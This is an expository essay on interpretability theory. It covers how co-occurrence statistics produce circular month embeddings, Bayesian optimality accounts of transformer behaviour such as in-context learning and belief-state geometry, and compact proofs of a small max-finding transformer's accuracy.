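Karkada and colleagues derive the shape for word-embedding models such as word2vec, which learn a list of numbers for each word from co-occurrence statistics alone. They went through English Wikipedia, about 2.7 billion words after cleaning, and counted how often each pair of words appeared within 16 words of each other, giving more weight to closer pairs. If P_ij is the resulting probability for words i and j, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities, the score for the pair is

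M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

The score is zero if the words co-occur as often as they would by chance, and about 0.67 if they co-occur twice as often. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that training word2vec approximately amounts to finding embeddings whose dot products match these scores. (A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results.) So we can work out the embeddings from the table of scores, without training.

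The derivation assumes that the score for two months depends only on the interval between them. Made-up scores for the four seasons show what follows from this:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Spring | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Autumn | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last number wrapping round to the front. A table like this is called a circulant matrix. If we give the seasons the values 1, 0, −1, 0 and multiply the table by this list, we get 3, 0, −3, 0, which is the same pattern three times as large. The pattern 0, 1, 0, −1 also triples, while the alternating pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 stays the same. These patterns are eigenvectors of the table, and the multipliers 3, 3 and 1 are their eigenvalues. The fourth eigenvector is the constant pattern 1, 1, 1, 1, but it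 shifts every season equally and drops out when we measure positions from their average.

The embeddings use these patterns as coordinates. Scaling each pattern to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue puts winter at (1.22, 0, 0.5), spring at (0, 1.22, −0.5), summer at (−1.22, 0, 0.5) and autumn at (0, −1.22, −0.5). In the first two coordinates the seasons go round a circle in order, and in the third they alternate up and down. The dot products equal the table's entries minus their average, 2.25. For example, the dot product of winter and spring is −0.25, which is their table entry of 2 minus 2.25.

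With twelve months, the patterns are waves. Let C(r) be the score for months r apart, and give month m the value cos(2πnm/12), a wave with n cycles a year. Multiplying the table by this wave gives, for month m, the sum over r of C(r) cos(2πn(m + r)/12). When we expand the cosine, the sine terms cancel because C(r) = C(−r). What is left is the original wave multiplied by

λ_n = Σ C(r) cos(2πnr/12).

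The matching sine wave has the same λ_n. Plotting a cosine against a sine of equal size gives a circle, so the once-a-year waves put the months in a circle in calendar order. The faster waves add ripples to the circle. All these waves are Fourier modes.

Which wave dominates depends on how quickly co-occurrence falls off with the interval. In Wikipedia the fall-off for months is close to exponential. Karkada and colleagues use units in which six months have length 1 and take the score to be exp(−distance/σ), summed over every trip round the year, because April comes after one January and before the next. The squared amplitude of the nth wave is then

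a_n² = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²).

For σ = 1, this gives 2/(1 + 9.87) ≈ 0.184 for the once-a-year wave and 2/(1 + 39.5) ≈ 0.049 for the twice-a-year wave. The main circle is therefore almost twice as wide as the first ripple, and a plot of the two strongest components shows a circle. The formula is exact only for a very large number of evenly spaced words. The version for twelve words gives 0.189 and 0.054, and the main circle accounts for about 61% of the months' total variance.

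The same formula shows when the circle would not stand out. If co-occurrence fell off ten times as fast, with σ = 0.1, the squared amplitudes would be 0.182 for the circle and 0.143 for the ripple. The months would still go round in order, but the ripple would be large enough to distort the circle. A description of where the months lie in one trained model does not show how their arrangement would change if the text were different.

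### How well the predictions fit

The assumption of symmetry holds up well in Wikipedia. The months' scores are close to a circulant table, and they fit the exponential curve except for the score of each month with itself, which doesn't affect the order of the waves. The word embeddings have the predicted shape, and the waves have the predicted relative sizes, but usually not the predicted absolute sizes. Karkada and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the derivation's simplifying assumption that the full table has no negative eigenvalues, when the real one has many.

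They also tested the theory on other kinds of words, such as historical years. Years don't wrap round, so the derivation predicts an open, rippled curve instead of a closed circle, and the embeddings for years from 1700 to 2020 form one. The curve has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that the symmetry assumed in the derivation fails there. If the smooth curve came from something about the models themselves, there would be no reason to expect kinks at those dates.

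The theory also accounts for the older finding that a linear probe can read a year or a map position from a model's activations. For a single dimension such as time, the bound on the squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/r when the probe uses the r strongest components, because each extra wave adds finer detail. The errors in Wikipedia embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020 followed the predicted trend.

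The evidence from US states is weaker. If co-occurrence depends only on distance, the strongest patterns should vary slowly across the map, and they do in word embeddings, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B. But Karkada and colleagues chose the co-occurrence model's two parameters by eye and left out Gemma's strongest pattern, which distinguished states whose names take two tokens, such as New York. That pattern comes from how Gemma splits text into tokens, so a theory based on distance would not predict it.

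The theorems cover only word embeddings. For the months in Gemma 2 2B, the evidence is that the activations after prompts like "The month of the year is March" have the predicted shape. There are reasons to expect this, including research suggesting that language models learn word-pair statistics before more complicated ones. But nobody has derived the circle for such a model the way the seasons' positions can be derived from their table.

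Because "May" is also a verb, its word embedding lies off the circle of months. When Gemma receives the word alone, its representation stays off the circle in every layer. When the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the representation moves towards the circle from layer to layer. Co-occurrence counts can account for the initial displacement, but the correction depends on the sentence, and Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of it.

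### Removing the evidence for the circle

If the months form a circle because of how often they appear near one another, removing those co-occurrences should destroy the circle. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting every month–month score to zero, as if any two months appeared together only by chance. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months (leaving out "May") still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products were close to the erased scores.

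The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Suppose that each word i has a favourite time of year t_i, and that its probability at time t is P(i)(1 + g(t − t_i)), where g has its peak at zero. Suppose also that, once we know the time of year, words occur independently of each other. Averaging over the year gives

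P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) [1 + K(t_i − t_j)],

where K depends only on the gap between the two words' favourite times. The symmetry that the original derivation had to assume now follows from the model.

It also follows that the circle should survive. With N seasonal words, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves and the gaps between them grow in proportion to N. Erasing the months' scores with one another changes only 144 entries, however large N is. A standard theorem on perturbed matrices implies that, for large N, the strongest patterns hardly change. An embedding with 1,000 dimensions can keep only the strongest patterns, so it fills in the missing scores from the season that the months share with thousands of other words. An embedding with enough dimensions to match the table exactly could also reproduce the zeros.

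Karkada and colleagues tested whether seasonal words are responsible for the calendar order. When they added ten of them to the twelve months, with all month–month scores still at zero, the embeddings recovered that order. Adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help. The test slightly favours seasonal words, because the researchers chose them by how strongly their embeddings related to those of the months. Randomly chosen words also reduced the error, though more slowly.

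The derivation shows that the month–month counts are enough to produce a circle, but the experiment shows that the circle doesn't depend on them. Someone who thought these counts caused the circle would have predicted the wrong result. The counts have a common cause, since the time of year explains why "December" appears with both "January" and "ski". The experiment altered only a table of counts for word embeddings, and the same test on a large language model would require training it again on edited text.

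Other experiments suggest that such structure can also arise without overlap in the words that follow. Long stretches of text almost never repeat, so a model rarely sees two continuations of the same context. To study this condition, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers on artificial languages in which each input had exactly one correct label. In one of these languages, an input contained an ID number, a shade of red or blue and a variety of one of four shapes, and the label was a combination such as "red circle". Nothing in the training target indicated that "red circle" and "red square" had anything in common, but early in training the models represented the two as similar. With enough capacity and training time, the similarity faded and the models moved towards keeping all eight labels equally far apart.

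The structure in this experiment still comes from the data, because the words for shades of red occur in the inputs for every red label. But the experiment is a problem for accounts that are based only on which outputs different contexts share, or that describe only the end point of training. A language model's representations may depend on how long it was trained as well as on its training data.

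### Whether the model uses the circle

The main objection is that the derivation explains why there is a circle but doesn't show that the circle affects any of the model's answers.

Engels and colleagues have the best evidence that models use the circle on which months or weekdays lie to compute their answers. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Four months from January is", found the plane containing the circle in the activations at the month's name, and moved the point in that plane from one month to another. They replaced everything outside the plane with its average so that no other copy of the month could interfere. In the early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation. In another test with weekdays, they put points at arbitrary places in the plane, including places where no day lies, and the answers indicated that Mistral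 uses a point's angle to determine the day.

Feucht and colleagues traced the sum to base-ten addition at the end of the prompt, and they patched activations in both directions between addition prompts and month prompts. When they copied the activations for "6+8=" into a prompt about months, the model tended to answer February, the month that 14 wraps round to. They also trained probes only on plain addition and used them to change the sum inside a months prompt. For "four months after March", changing the internal 7 to a 6 should turn July into June. These interventions generally shifted the answers as predicted, but only after the researchers made the signal ten times stronger than normal.

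The two sets of results are compatible. Changing a point on the circle from January to March tests whether the model gets the month from the circle, but not what it does with the month afterwards. The answer would change whether the model rotates the point or looks up the month's number and adds to it. At least for the Llama models, Engels and colleagues went beyond this evidence when they called the circles the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Mistral might still work differently, since Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that involve adding.

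The addition itself does use periodic structure. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models place numbers on a helix and manipulate it to add. In Llama's layer 18, the sum of a month and an offset has features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, as one would expect for ordinary numbers. Someone who inferred the method for adding months from the statistics of month names would instead have looked for circles with a period of twelve. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, which presents the same results, gives a network's finite number of parameters as a reason to share one mechanism between tasks, a constraint that cannot be inferred from the co-occurrence of months.

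Karkada and colleagues could fairly reply that they set out to explain the geometry and did so. They propose dividing interpretability into two programmes, one to predict which structures training will produce and the other to describe how those structures work together to produce behaviour. This division is reasonable, and it makes explaining month sums a task for the second programme.

### Following average representations through the layers

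A co-occurrence table gives each word one fixed position, while a transformer changes a word's representation at every layer. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, try to extend the statistical approach to those changes. They run the model on a large body of text and measure how much each attention head attends from one word to another on average, for example from "October" to "was". They call this average the head's mean field.

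Then, without using the original text, they start from the input embeddings and apply the averaged attention and the model's own MLPs layer by layer, never correcting the result against the real activations. This method has no parameters to fit. It predicts how each word's average representation changes from layer to layer in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B, and does so better than several alternatives, including one built from co-occurrence.

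The drawback is that the averages describe how a trained model behaves on text, so a researcher can't obtain them from the text alone. They therefore explain less about where the structure came from than the derivation of the circle does. However, Adler and colleagues find that average attention correlates strongly with co-occurrence, and they think this helps explain why predictions from word counts succeed in large models that learn from much more than word counts.

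How much the averages capture also depends on the stage of training. Adler and colleagues replaced every attention head with its mean field in three sizes of Pythia, a family of models with saved copies from throughout training. Early in training, the replacement left the loss on real text unchanged, which means attention was not yet doing anything useful that depended on the particular passage. The replacement began to increase the loss around the time the models developed induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text, and the increase grew as training continued.

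The average representation of "November" over a whole body of text can't by itself explain how a model adds months. That average is the same whether the prompt asks for the month five months after November or six, but the model has to give a different answer to each.

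## Optimality accounts: the model does what an ideal learner would do

An optimality account works out what the best possible predictor of a text would do and checks whether the trained model does the same. For example, such a predictor would give different answers to "five months after November" and "six months after November", because different words follow them. If the model matches the predictor, the proposed explanation is that it behaves this way because doing so is the best solution to its training problem. Researchers can use such an account to predict behaviour without looking at the weights. It also covers how a model should combine what it learned in training with what is in the prompt, which word counts leave out.

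### Rational analysis

The method comes from psychology, where John Anderson set it out in 1990 under the name rational analysis. Anderson argued that a mind's goal, its environment and the limits on its computing power define the problem it has to solve. A researcher states all three, works out the best behaviour under those conditions and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher looks for something missing from the statement of the problem.

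*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from biology. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds a year and digs them up months later. Its relative the scrub jay depends much less on buried food and, as one would expect, does worse on tests of spatial memory.

For a language model, McCoy and colleagues take the goal to be predicting the next token, the environment to be text from the Internet, and the limits to be those of the transformer architecture. Other researchers choose a different goal, such as maximizing the margin between the right answer and the alternatives.

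A predictor usually doesn't know which process produced the text. A Bayes-optimal predictor starts with a prior, which gives each possible process a probability. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it reads the text, and uses them as weights to average the processes' predictions. If the prior is right, no other predictor has a lower expected loss. Ku and colleagues place this kind of analysis at Marr's computational level. They argue that the optimum is useful even when a model only roughly approximates it, because the model's departures from it show which behaviour needs another kind of explanation.

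### Embers of autoregression

"Embers of Autoregression", by McCoy and colleagues, was one of the first attempts to apply this reasoning to large language models. Autoregression means next-token prediction, and the "embers" are traces of it in tasks that seem unrelated to predicting text. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Each coded message has exactly one correct decoding, so it shouldn't matter how common the decoded sentence is.

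By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong decoding and the second would make no difference. But a model's estimates are never perfect. Suppose it estimates that the coded message is six times as probable under the right decoding as under a wrong one, but the wrong sentence is ten times as common in ordinary text. The model would then favour the wrong answer by ten to six. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a good text predictor should behave roughly as if it calculated these two factors, not that the model actually calculates them.

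They predicted that models would favour probable answers, as GPT-4 did when counting letters, and would do worse on rare tasks and, to a lesser degree, on improbable inputs. When letters were shifted 13 places, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly if the answer was a probable sentence and 13% if it was an improbable string of words. Some of its mistakes were close to the right answer but more ordinary, such as "Annabeth" for the invented name "Annathon". GPT-4 also did much better with a shift of 13, which people use online to hide spoilers, than with a shift of 2, which is no harder but about 60 times rarer in Internet text.

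A year later the group tested o1, which OpenAI had trained to work through problems in a written chain of thought before answering (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It was mostly as accurate on rare tasks as on common ones, but the gap returned when the tasks were harder, such as sorting words that all began with the same letter. Even where accuracy was equal, o1 sometimes used more tokens on the rare version. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost perfectly, but used far more tokens than it did for first letters.

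Companies have since replaced all these models with much stronger ones, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The analysis predicted that accuracy would be higher for probable answers, but not how much higher, because nobody can work out the best possible predictor of Internet text.

### In-context learning

To compare a model with a calculated optimum, researchers generate the training data themselves. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, did this for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from the prompt without any change to its weights. They trained small transformers from scratch on three kinds of task:

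- **Balls and urns.** An urn holds balls of several types in fixed proportions. The model receives a series of draws from one urn and predicts the next ball.
- **Linear regression.** The model receives pairs of inputs and outputs, where each output is a fixed weighted sum of the input's entries plus some noise. It predicts the output for a new input.
- **Classification.** The model receives noisy items labelled 0 or 1, followed by one of the items again without its label. It predicts the label.

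In each case they drew a number of tasks, D, at random from a wide distribution and trained only on those. With urns, D is the number of different urns that appear in training. Two ideal predictors are possible. The memorizing predictor is restricted to the D training tasks and estimates which of them the prompt comes from. The generalizing predictor makes no use of those tasks and allows for any task from the wide distribution.

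Suppose the balls are red or blue, and training used only two urns, one with 20% red balls and the other with 80%. The prompt shows three reds and a blue. This sequence has probability 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024 from the mostly red urn and 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064 from the other, so the memorizing predictor assigns 94% probability to the mostly red urn and a 76% chance to the next ball being red. The generalizing predictor, which allows for any proportion, adds one to each count and gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%.

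The memorizing predictor is Bayes-optimal for the training data, so one might expect training to lead straight to it. Earlier experiments had found otherwise. When there were many tasks, transformers behaved like the generalizing predictor, and with an intermediate number they generalized first and memorized later. Wurgaft and colleagues explain both results by supposing that training resembles an ideal learner's choice between the two predictors, with a prior that favours simple ones. After N training steps, the log of the odds in favour of memorizing is

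η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK^β.

The first term is the evidence for memorizing. ΔL is the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's. The exponent comes from the well-known finding that a network's loss falls as a power of the amount of data, so evidence grows more slowly than the number of steps. With α = 0.5, doubling the evidence takes four times as many steps. The constant γ sets the scale.

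The second term is the penalty for complexity, and it grows with D because the memorizing predictor includes a list of all the tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated the complexity K of each predictor by compressing its code and data with several standard programs and taking the smallest result. ΔK^β is log 2 times the difference between the two complexities after each is raised to the power β. The transformer's output should then be a weighted average of the two predictions, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^−η) on the memorizing predictor. When η is 0 the two count equally, and when η is 2 the memorizing predictor gets 88% of the weight.

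The crossover from generalizing to memorizing comes when η is zero, at

N* = [ΔK^β / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

With α = 0.5, the outer exponent is 2. If the complexity term is 100 and γΔL is 0.5, the crossover comes after 200² = 40,000 steps. Doubling the complexity term to 200 makes the crossover four times as late, at 400² = 160,000 steps. Adding tasks also reduces ΔL, because predictions based on a long enough list of known urns are much the same as predictions that allow for every possible urn. If ΔL is close enough to zero, the crossover may never come in practice.

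The formula has three free parameters, α, β and γ. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to the transformer's predictions at some combinations of N and D, then used the formula to predict its output at others. They repeated this for 72 sets of results, varying the size of the MLPs, the length of the prompt and the dimension of the tasks. The fit was close, with a mean R² of 0.97 for regression, a mean agreement of 0.92 for classification and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for urns. They also altered the formula and report that it works only with the constraints they assumed.

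They also derived new predictions from the formula. The crossover time should grow faster than in proportion to the number of tasks, and it did, although the last two crossovers they observed departed from the predicted curve. Behaviour should change fastest near the crossover, and this also happened. Finally, a transformer trained on many tasks should keep moving slowly towards memorizing, whereas an earlier study had concluded that it only gets closer to generalizing. The new measurements showed the slow movement towards memorizing.

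All of these comparisons concern the transformer's predictions, and two learners with different beliefs can make the same prediction. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives an example from regression with two unknown weights. The only observation is that the input (1, 1) gave the output 1. A learner that starts with a bell-shaped prior on each weight concludes that both are probably around a half. A learner that expects most weights to be zero concludes that one is probably near 1, without knowing which. For the input (1, −1), both predict zero on average, but the first learner expects an output near zero and the second expects one near 1 or −1.

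Aswadi and colleagues therefore estimated the beliefs from text that the model generates. For a model trained on coin flips, they had it generate many long sequences from an empty prompt and recorded the proportion of ones in each. The distribution of these proportions is the model's implicit prior over the coin's bias, and it closely matched the uniform prior used in training. When they started from a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the distribution closely matched the correct Bayesian posterior. They also applied the method to urns, regression and sequences in which each token depends on the one before. They again found that more tasks moved the models towards generalizing, and that with an intermediate number of tasks the models generalized first and memorized later. This makes it less likely that the earlier results came from comparing only predictions.

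### The shape of an optimal predictor's beliefs

An optimality account can also make predictions about a network's activations. Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov processes (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024). Such a process moves between hidden states at random and outputs a token with each move. The next move depends only on the current state, but an observer who receives only the tokens has to infer which state that is.

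One of their example processes repeatedly outputs a 0, then a 1, then a random binary digit. It has three hidden states, according to which of these comes next. At the start, an observer who knows the process but not the position gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 1. This was certain if the fixed 1 was due, but had a probability of only 1/2 if the random digit was due. The observer therefore gives probability 2/3 to a random digit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If the next token is 0, the same reasoning gives probability 1/2 each to the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 coming next.

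Each belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. The triangle is a simplex, which has more dimensions when there are more states. An optimal predictor has to keep track of its position in the simplex, even when different positions give the same prediction for the next token. In the example, the observer expects 0 and 1 equally both at the start and after the sequence 1, 0. If the next token is 0, the probability that a 1 follows is 2/3 from the start but 1 after the sequence. A predictor that treated the two situations alike would therefore do worse one step later.

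The main test used Mess3, a process with three hidden states. The possible beliefs about those states form a fractal in the triangle. Shai and colleagues calculated the correct belief for every input and used linear regression to look for it in the transformer's 64-dimensional activations. They fitted W and c in b ≈ Wa + c, where a is the activation and b is the belief. The regression recovered the fractal, even when they fitted W and c on 20% of the data and applied them to the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so a flexible fit alone could not have produced the fractal.

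For Mess3, however, the next-token probabilities have much the same geometry as the beliefs, so a network that stored only those probabilities could also show the fractal. Another process makes it possible to tell the two apart, because many of its 36 possible beliefs give the same next-token prediction. It outputs two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. Distances between the transformer's representations followed distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). Shai and colleagues found this structure only by combining the activations from all the layers.

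This is good evidence that the transformers contain the information an optimal predictor needs, but weaker evidence that they work by updating beliefs. A probe like this can't show that they do, and Shai and colleagues say they did not test it. Optimal prediction also doesn't require the linear layout they found. A transformer with weights set by hand perfectly predicts the process with the three bits, but its activations don't represent the beliefs linearly. The layout must therefore depend partly on training.

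*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, supports this. It trained transformers on five independent processes, each with three hidden states, combined so that every token encoded one output from each process. A predictor could track the probability of every combination of states, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or track the five processes separately, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. Both give perfect predictions. In the trained transformers, about 11 dimensions held 95% of the variation in activations, and the result was similar in a network with 480 dimensions, which had room for all 242.

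The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. Each token was now evidence about either all five processes or none, so the best beliefs about them became linked, and tracking the processes separately lost information. The transformers still began with a ten-dimensional representation. They moved to more dimensions later in training if there was a lot of noise, and otherwise stayed close to ten. Someone who knew only the optimum would have predicted the wrong representation for early training.

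### Whether anything can be made optimal

Critics say that no result can refute an optimality account. If a model departs from the proposed optimum, a researcher can change the prior, the goal or the constraints until the behaviour counts as optimal.

Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, makes a precise version of this charge against a theory of human reading. Surprisal theory holds that the effort of reading a word u in a context c is

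d(u | c) = −a log q(u | c) + b(c),

where q is the probability that some language model gives the word, a is a positive constant and b depends only on the context. Improbable words should therefore take longer to read. The trouble is the phrase "some language model". Whatever the measured effort, we can define

q(u | c) = exp(−d(u | c)) / Z(c),

where Z(c) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then −log q equals d plus log Z(c), which is exactly what the theory requires, with a = 1. Suppose three possible next words have difficulties of 1, 2 and 3. The formula gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the difficulties had been 3, 2 and 1, it would have given the same probabilities in reverse order, and the theory would have fitted just as well.

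For about two decades, psychologists avoided the problem by assuming that q should match the text people write. This made the theory testable, because better language models should then predict reading times better. They do, but only up to a point, after which improving the model makes the predictions worse. One could answer that readers are optimal within the limits of their memory. Cotterell accepts this if independent evidence fixes the limits, but otherwise any failure can be blamed on some limit and the theory is untestable again.

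Cotterell's argument concerns human readers, but a similar one applies to artificial networks. No predictor has a lower expected loss on the text a language model generates than the model itself, however bad the model is. Every language model is therefore optimal for some environment, so pointing this out explains nothing about a particular model.

Priors inferred from behaviour have the same weakness. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked which cipher shift had produced them. The strings contain no evidence for any of the 26 shifts, but each model had its own clear preferences. Cheng and colleagues summarise these preferences as a prior, and state that they don't assume the models do Bayesian inference. This prior may help predict what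 a model will do with a real cipher, but it can't explain the preferences it was calculated from.

### Predictions for conditions outside training

The obvious reply is to fix the goal, prior and constraints without looking at the behaviour, and then predict something new. The accounts described so far meet this standard to different degrees.

*Embers of Autoregression* took its goal and environment from how companies train language models, and its predictions could have failed. The later study of o1 was a weaker test. McCoy and colleagues attribute the improvement to OpenAI's training for reasoning and the remaining errors to next-token prediction. If the errors had disappeared, they could have attributed that to the reasoning training too.

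Wurgaft and colleagues took the form of their constraints from earlier research and measured complexity separately, but they fitted the strength of the constraints to the transformer's behaviour, using three numbers. Three numbers are too few to fit every possible pattern of behaviour, and the tests at new values of N and D show that the formula does more than redescribe the data. The claim to optimality is less secure. The generalizing predictor is optimal only if the problem includes a preference for simplicity. It isn't the best predictor for the training data, and some researchers have called models that follow it non-Bayesian. Wurgaft and colleagues accept this, and say that researchers should ask under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. There is good evidence that networks favour simple solutions, but the account assumes this preference and doesn't explain it.

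In the belief-state experiments, the hidden process alone determines the predicted shape, and only the regression used to find that shape is fitted. This approach is hard to scale to natural language, because nobody knows the hidden process and representing beliefs about its state would take more dimensions than a transformer has.

Feder and Urbanke's *Learning Source Structure* (2026) comes closest to what Cotterell asks for. They trained transformers on sequences from known families and calculated the Bayes-optimal predictor from the family and the prior, without fitting any parameters to the transformers. They then tested the transformers and the predictor under conditions absent from training.

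In one family, each token stood for a pair of values that changed independently of each other. For the test, Feder and Urbanke shuffled the token labels, so that the values the predictor read from them were no longer independent. A predictor that assumes independence can't learn this dependence, however long the sequence is. Its loss should therefore stay above the minimum by an amount that one can calculate in advance, here 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the excess was 2.299 bits for the Bayesian predictor and 2.309 for the transformer.

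Another test measured the transformer's predictions right after a token's first appearance, when the sequence had given no direct evidence of what usually follows it. In one family, some tokens are common whichever token comes before them. The transformer used this pattern, and its predictions were 0.793 bits better than giving every token equal probability. In a family without such shared preferences, it gave all tokens almost equal probability, as a good predictor should.

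Some of the predictions were weaker tests than others. When the rules for both values changed in the middle of a sequence, the predicted extra loss was 0.345 bits, twice that from changing one, and the measured extra loss was 0.350 bits. But Feder and Urbanke point out that any predictor that handles the two values separately and in the same way would show this doubling, whether or not it was close to the Bayesian optimum.

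### Whether training reaches the optimum

Even when the problem is fixed in advance, a network may not learn the Bayes-optimal predictor. That predictor has the lowest expected loss, and gradient descent lowers the loss, so training pushes the network towards it. But the network may be too small, training may stop too early, or the network may settle on a different solution.

Feder and Urbanke's results include a case where some transformers did not reach the optimum. In a harder version of the task with paired values, every sequence used a new, unknown code to turn the pairs into tokens. After 1,024 tokens, the optimal predictor's loss was 0.038 bits above the minimum. Two-layer transformers were 0.134 and 0.143 bits above the minimum, slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. Transformers with eight layers and four times as much training data reached 0.040. The optimum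 was the same for all of them, so it can't explain why the two-layer ones failed.

I think the optimum is more than a description of how the networks that reach it behave, because changing the training problem changes their behaviour in the way the account predicts.

Feder and Urbanke trained one model on coins that came up heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with every possible bias. On the same test sequences from 20% and 80% coins, the first model's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower. The difference between the two corresponding Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits. They also trained a transformer on sequences with the tokens shuffled, so that it could not learn to copy what had followed a token earlier. On unshuffled sequences from one setting of the source, its loss after 64 tokens was 0.263 bits per token higher than a normally trained transformer's,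 compared with 0.262 in the Bayesian calculation.

These experiments show how the models would have behaved with different training data, so they answer what Woodward calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. They support the claim that the models behave as they do because of the problem they were trained on. They don't show how the models produce this behaviour, and Feder and Urbanke say that matching losses do not establish that a transformer computes a posterior.

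The evidence also comes from artificial data and networks with at most 26 million weights. Nobody can calculate the Bayes-optimal predictor for the text that Llama-3.1-8B was trained on. That predictor would presumably give April as the month five months after November, but this doesn't explain why Llama makes more mistakes when the sum passes twelve. Sums that run into the next year may be rarer in text, in which case the errors would be another ember of autoregression. To test that, someone would have to count the sums in the training text, predict the errors from the counts, and compare the result with the failed conversions that Feucht and colleagues found inside the network.

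## Proofs as a measure of how much has been explained

Nobody can test a model on every input it might receive, but a proof can cover every input in a stated set. Some researchers also use proofs to measure how good an explanation is. If people understand why a network gets the right answers, proving that it does so should take less work than running it on every input. In the AXRP podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross discusses this as a way to check whether interpretability work succeeds.

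The theorems have the form "on this set of inputs, the model's average score is at least b". If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, b is a lower bound on accuracy. The quality of a proof depends on its tightness and on the amount of computation it takes to check, usually counted in arithmetic operations. Tightness is b divided by the true accuracy, so if a model is right 99.9% of the time, a proof that it is right at least 95% of the time has a tightness of about 0.95.

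Running the model on every input and counting the right answers is a valid proof. Its bound b is perfectly tight because it equals the true accuracy, but the proof takes the most computation and doesn't explain why the answers are right. At the other extreme, proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation. A compact proof takes less computation to check than running the model on every input. On this view, an explanation is good to the extent that it leads to a compact proof with a tight bound.

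The complete record of a network's computation is a poor explanation by this measure, although it fits Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of a mechanistic explanation. In the talk *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross calls such a record useless for many applications. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading mechanistic explanations on accuracy and simplicity together.

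### A transformer that finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. There are only 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so it is easy to find a model's true accuracy by running it on all of them.

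The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one raises its attention score by about 1.24 on average. Attention grows exponentially with the score, so a number gets about e^1.24 ≈ 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. If a sequence contains 62, 61 and two much smaller numbers, 62 gets about 77% of the attention. The scores hardly depend on which number comes last or on the order of the others. Copying works except for numbers up to about 6, and only about 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of those. The last number also affects the output directly, bypassing the head, but this effect is small.

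Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation, applied to the weights of any model of this type, never gives a figure above the model's true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for one model. A mistaken explanation therefore leads to a bound that is low but still valid.

The explanation helps by reducing the number of cases in the calculation. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from the four positions. Gross and colleagues use this to prove that the model is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences, which have the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other number. For 40, 62, 3, 0, the simpler sequences include 40, 62, 40, 0 and 3, 62, 3, 0, so the calculation doesn't have to check 40 and 3 together. Order barely matters either, so the calculation can use only the least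 favourable order each time. Gross and colleagues count 1,048,576 remaining cases.

The next reduction relies on larger numbers getting more attention whichever number comes last. When the largest number is 62, both 3 and 40 get almost none, so it hardly matters what the head would copy from them. The calculation can therefore treat every number well below the largest as if it were the most harmful of them, which leaves about 65,536 cases. But when another number is too close to the largest, the calculation has to count the sequence as an error.

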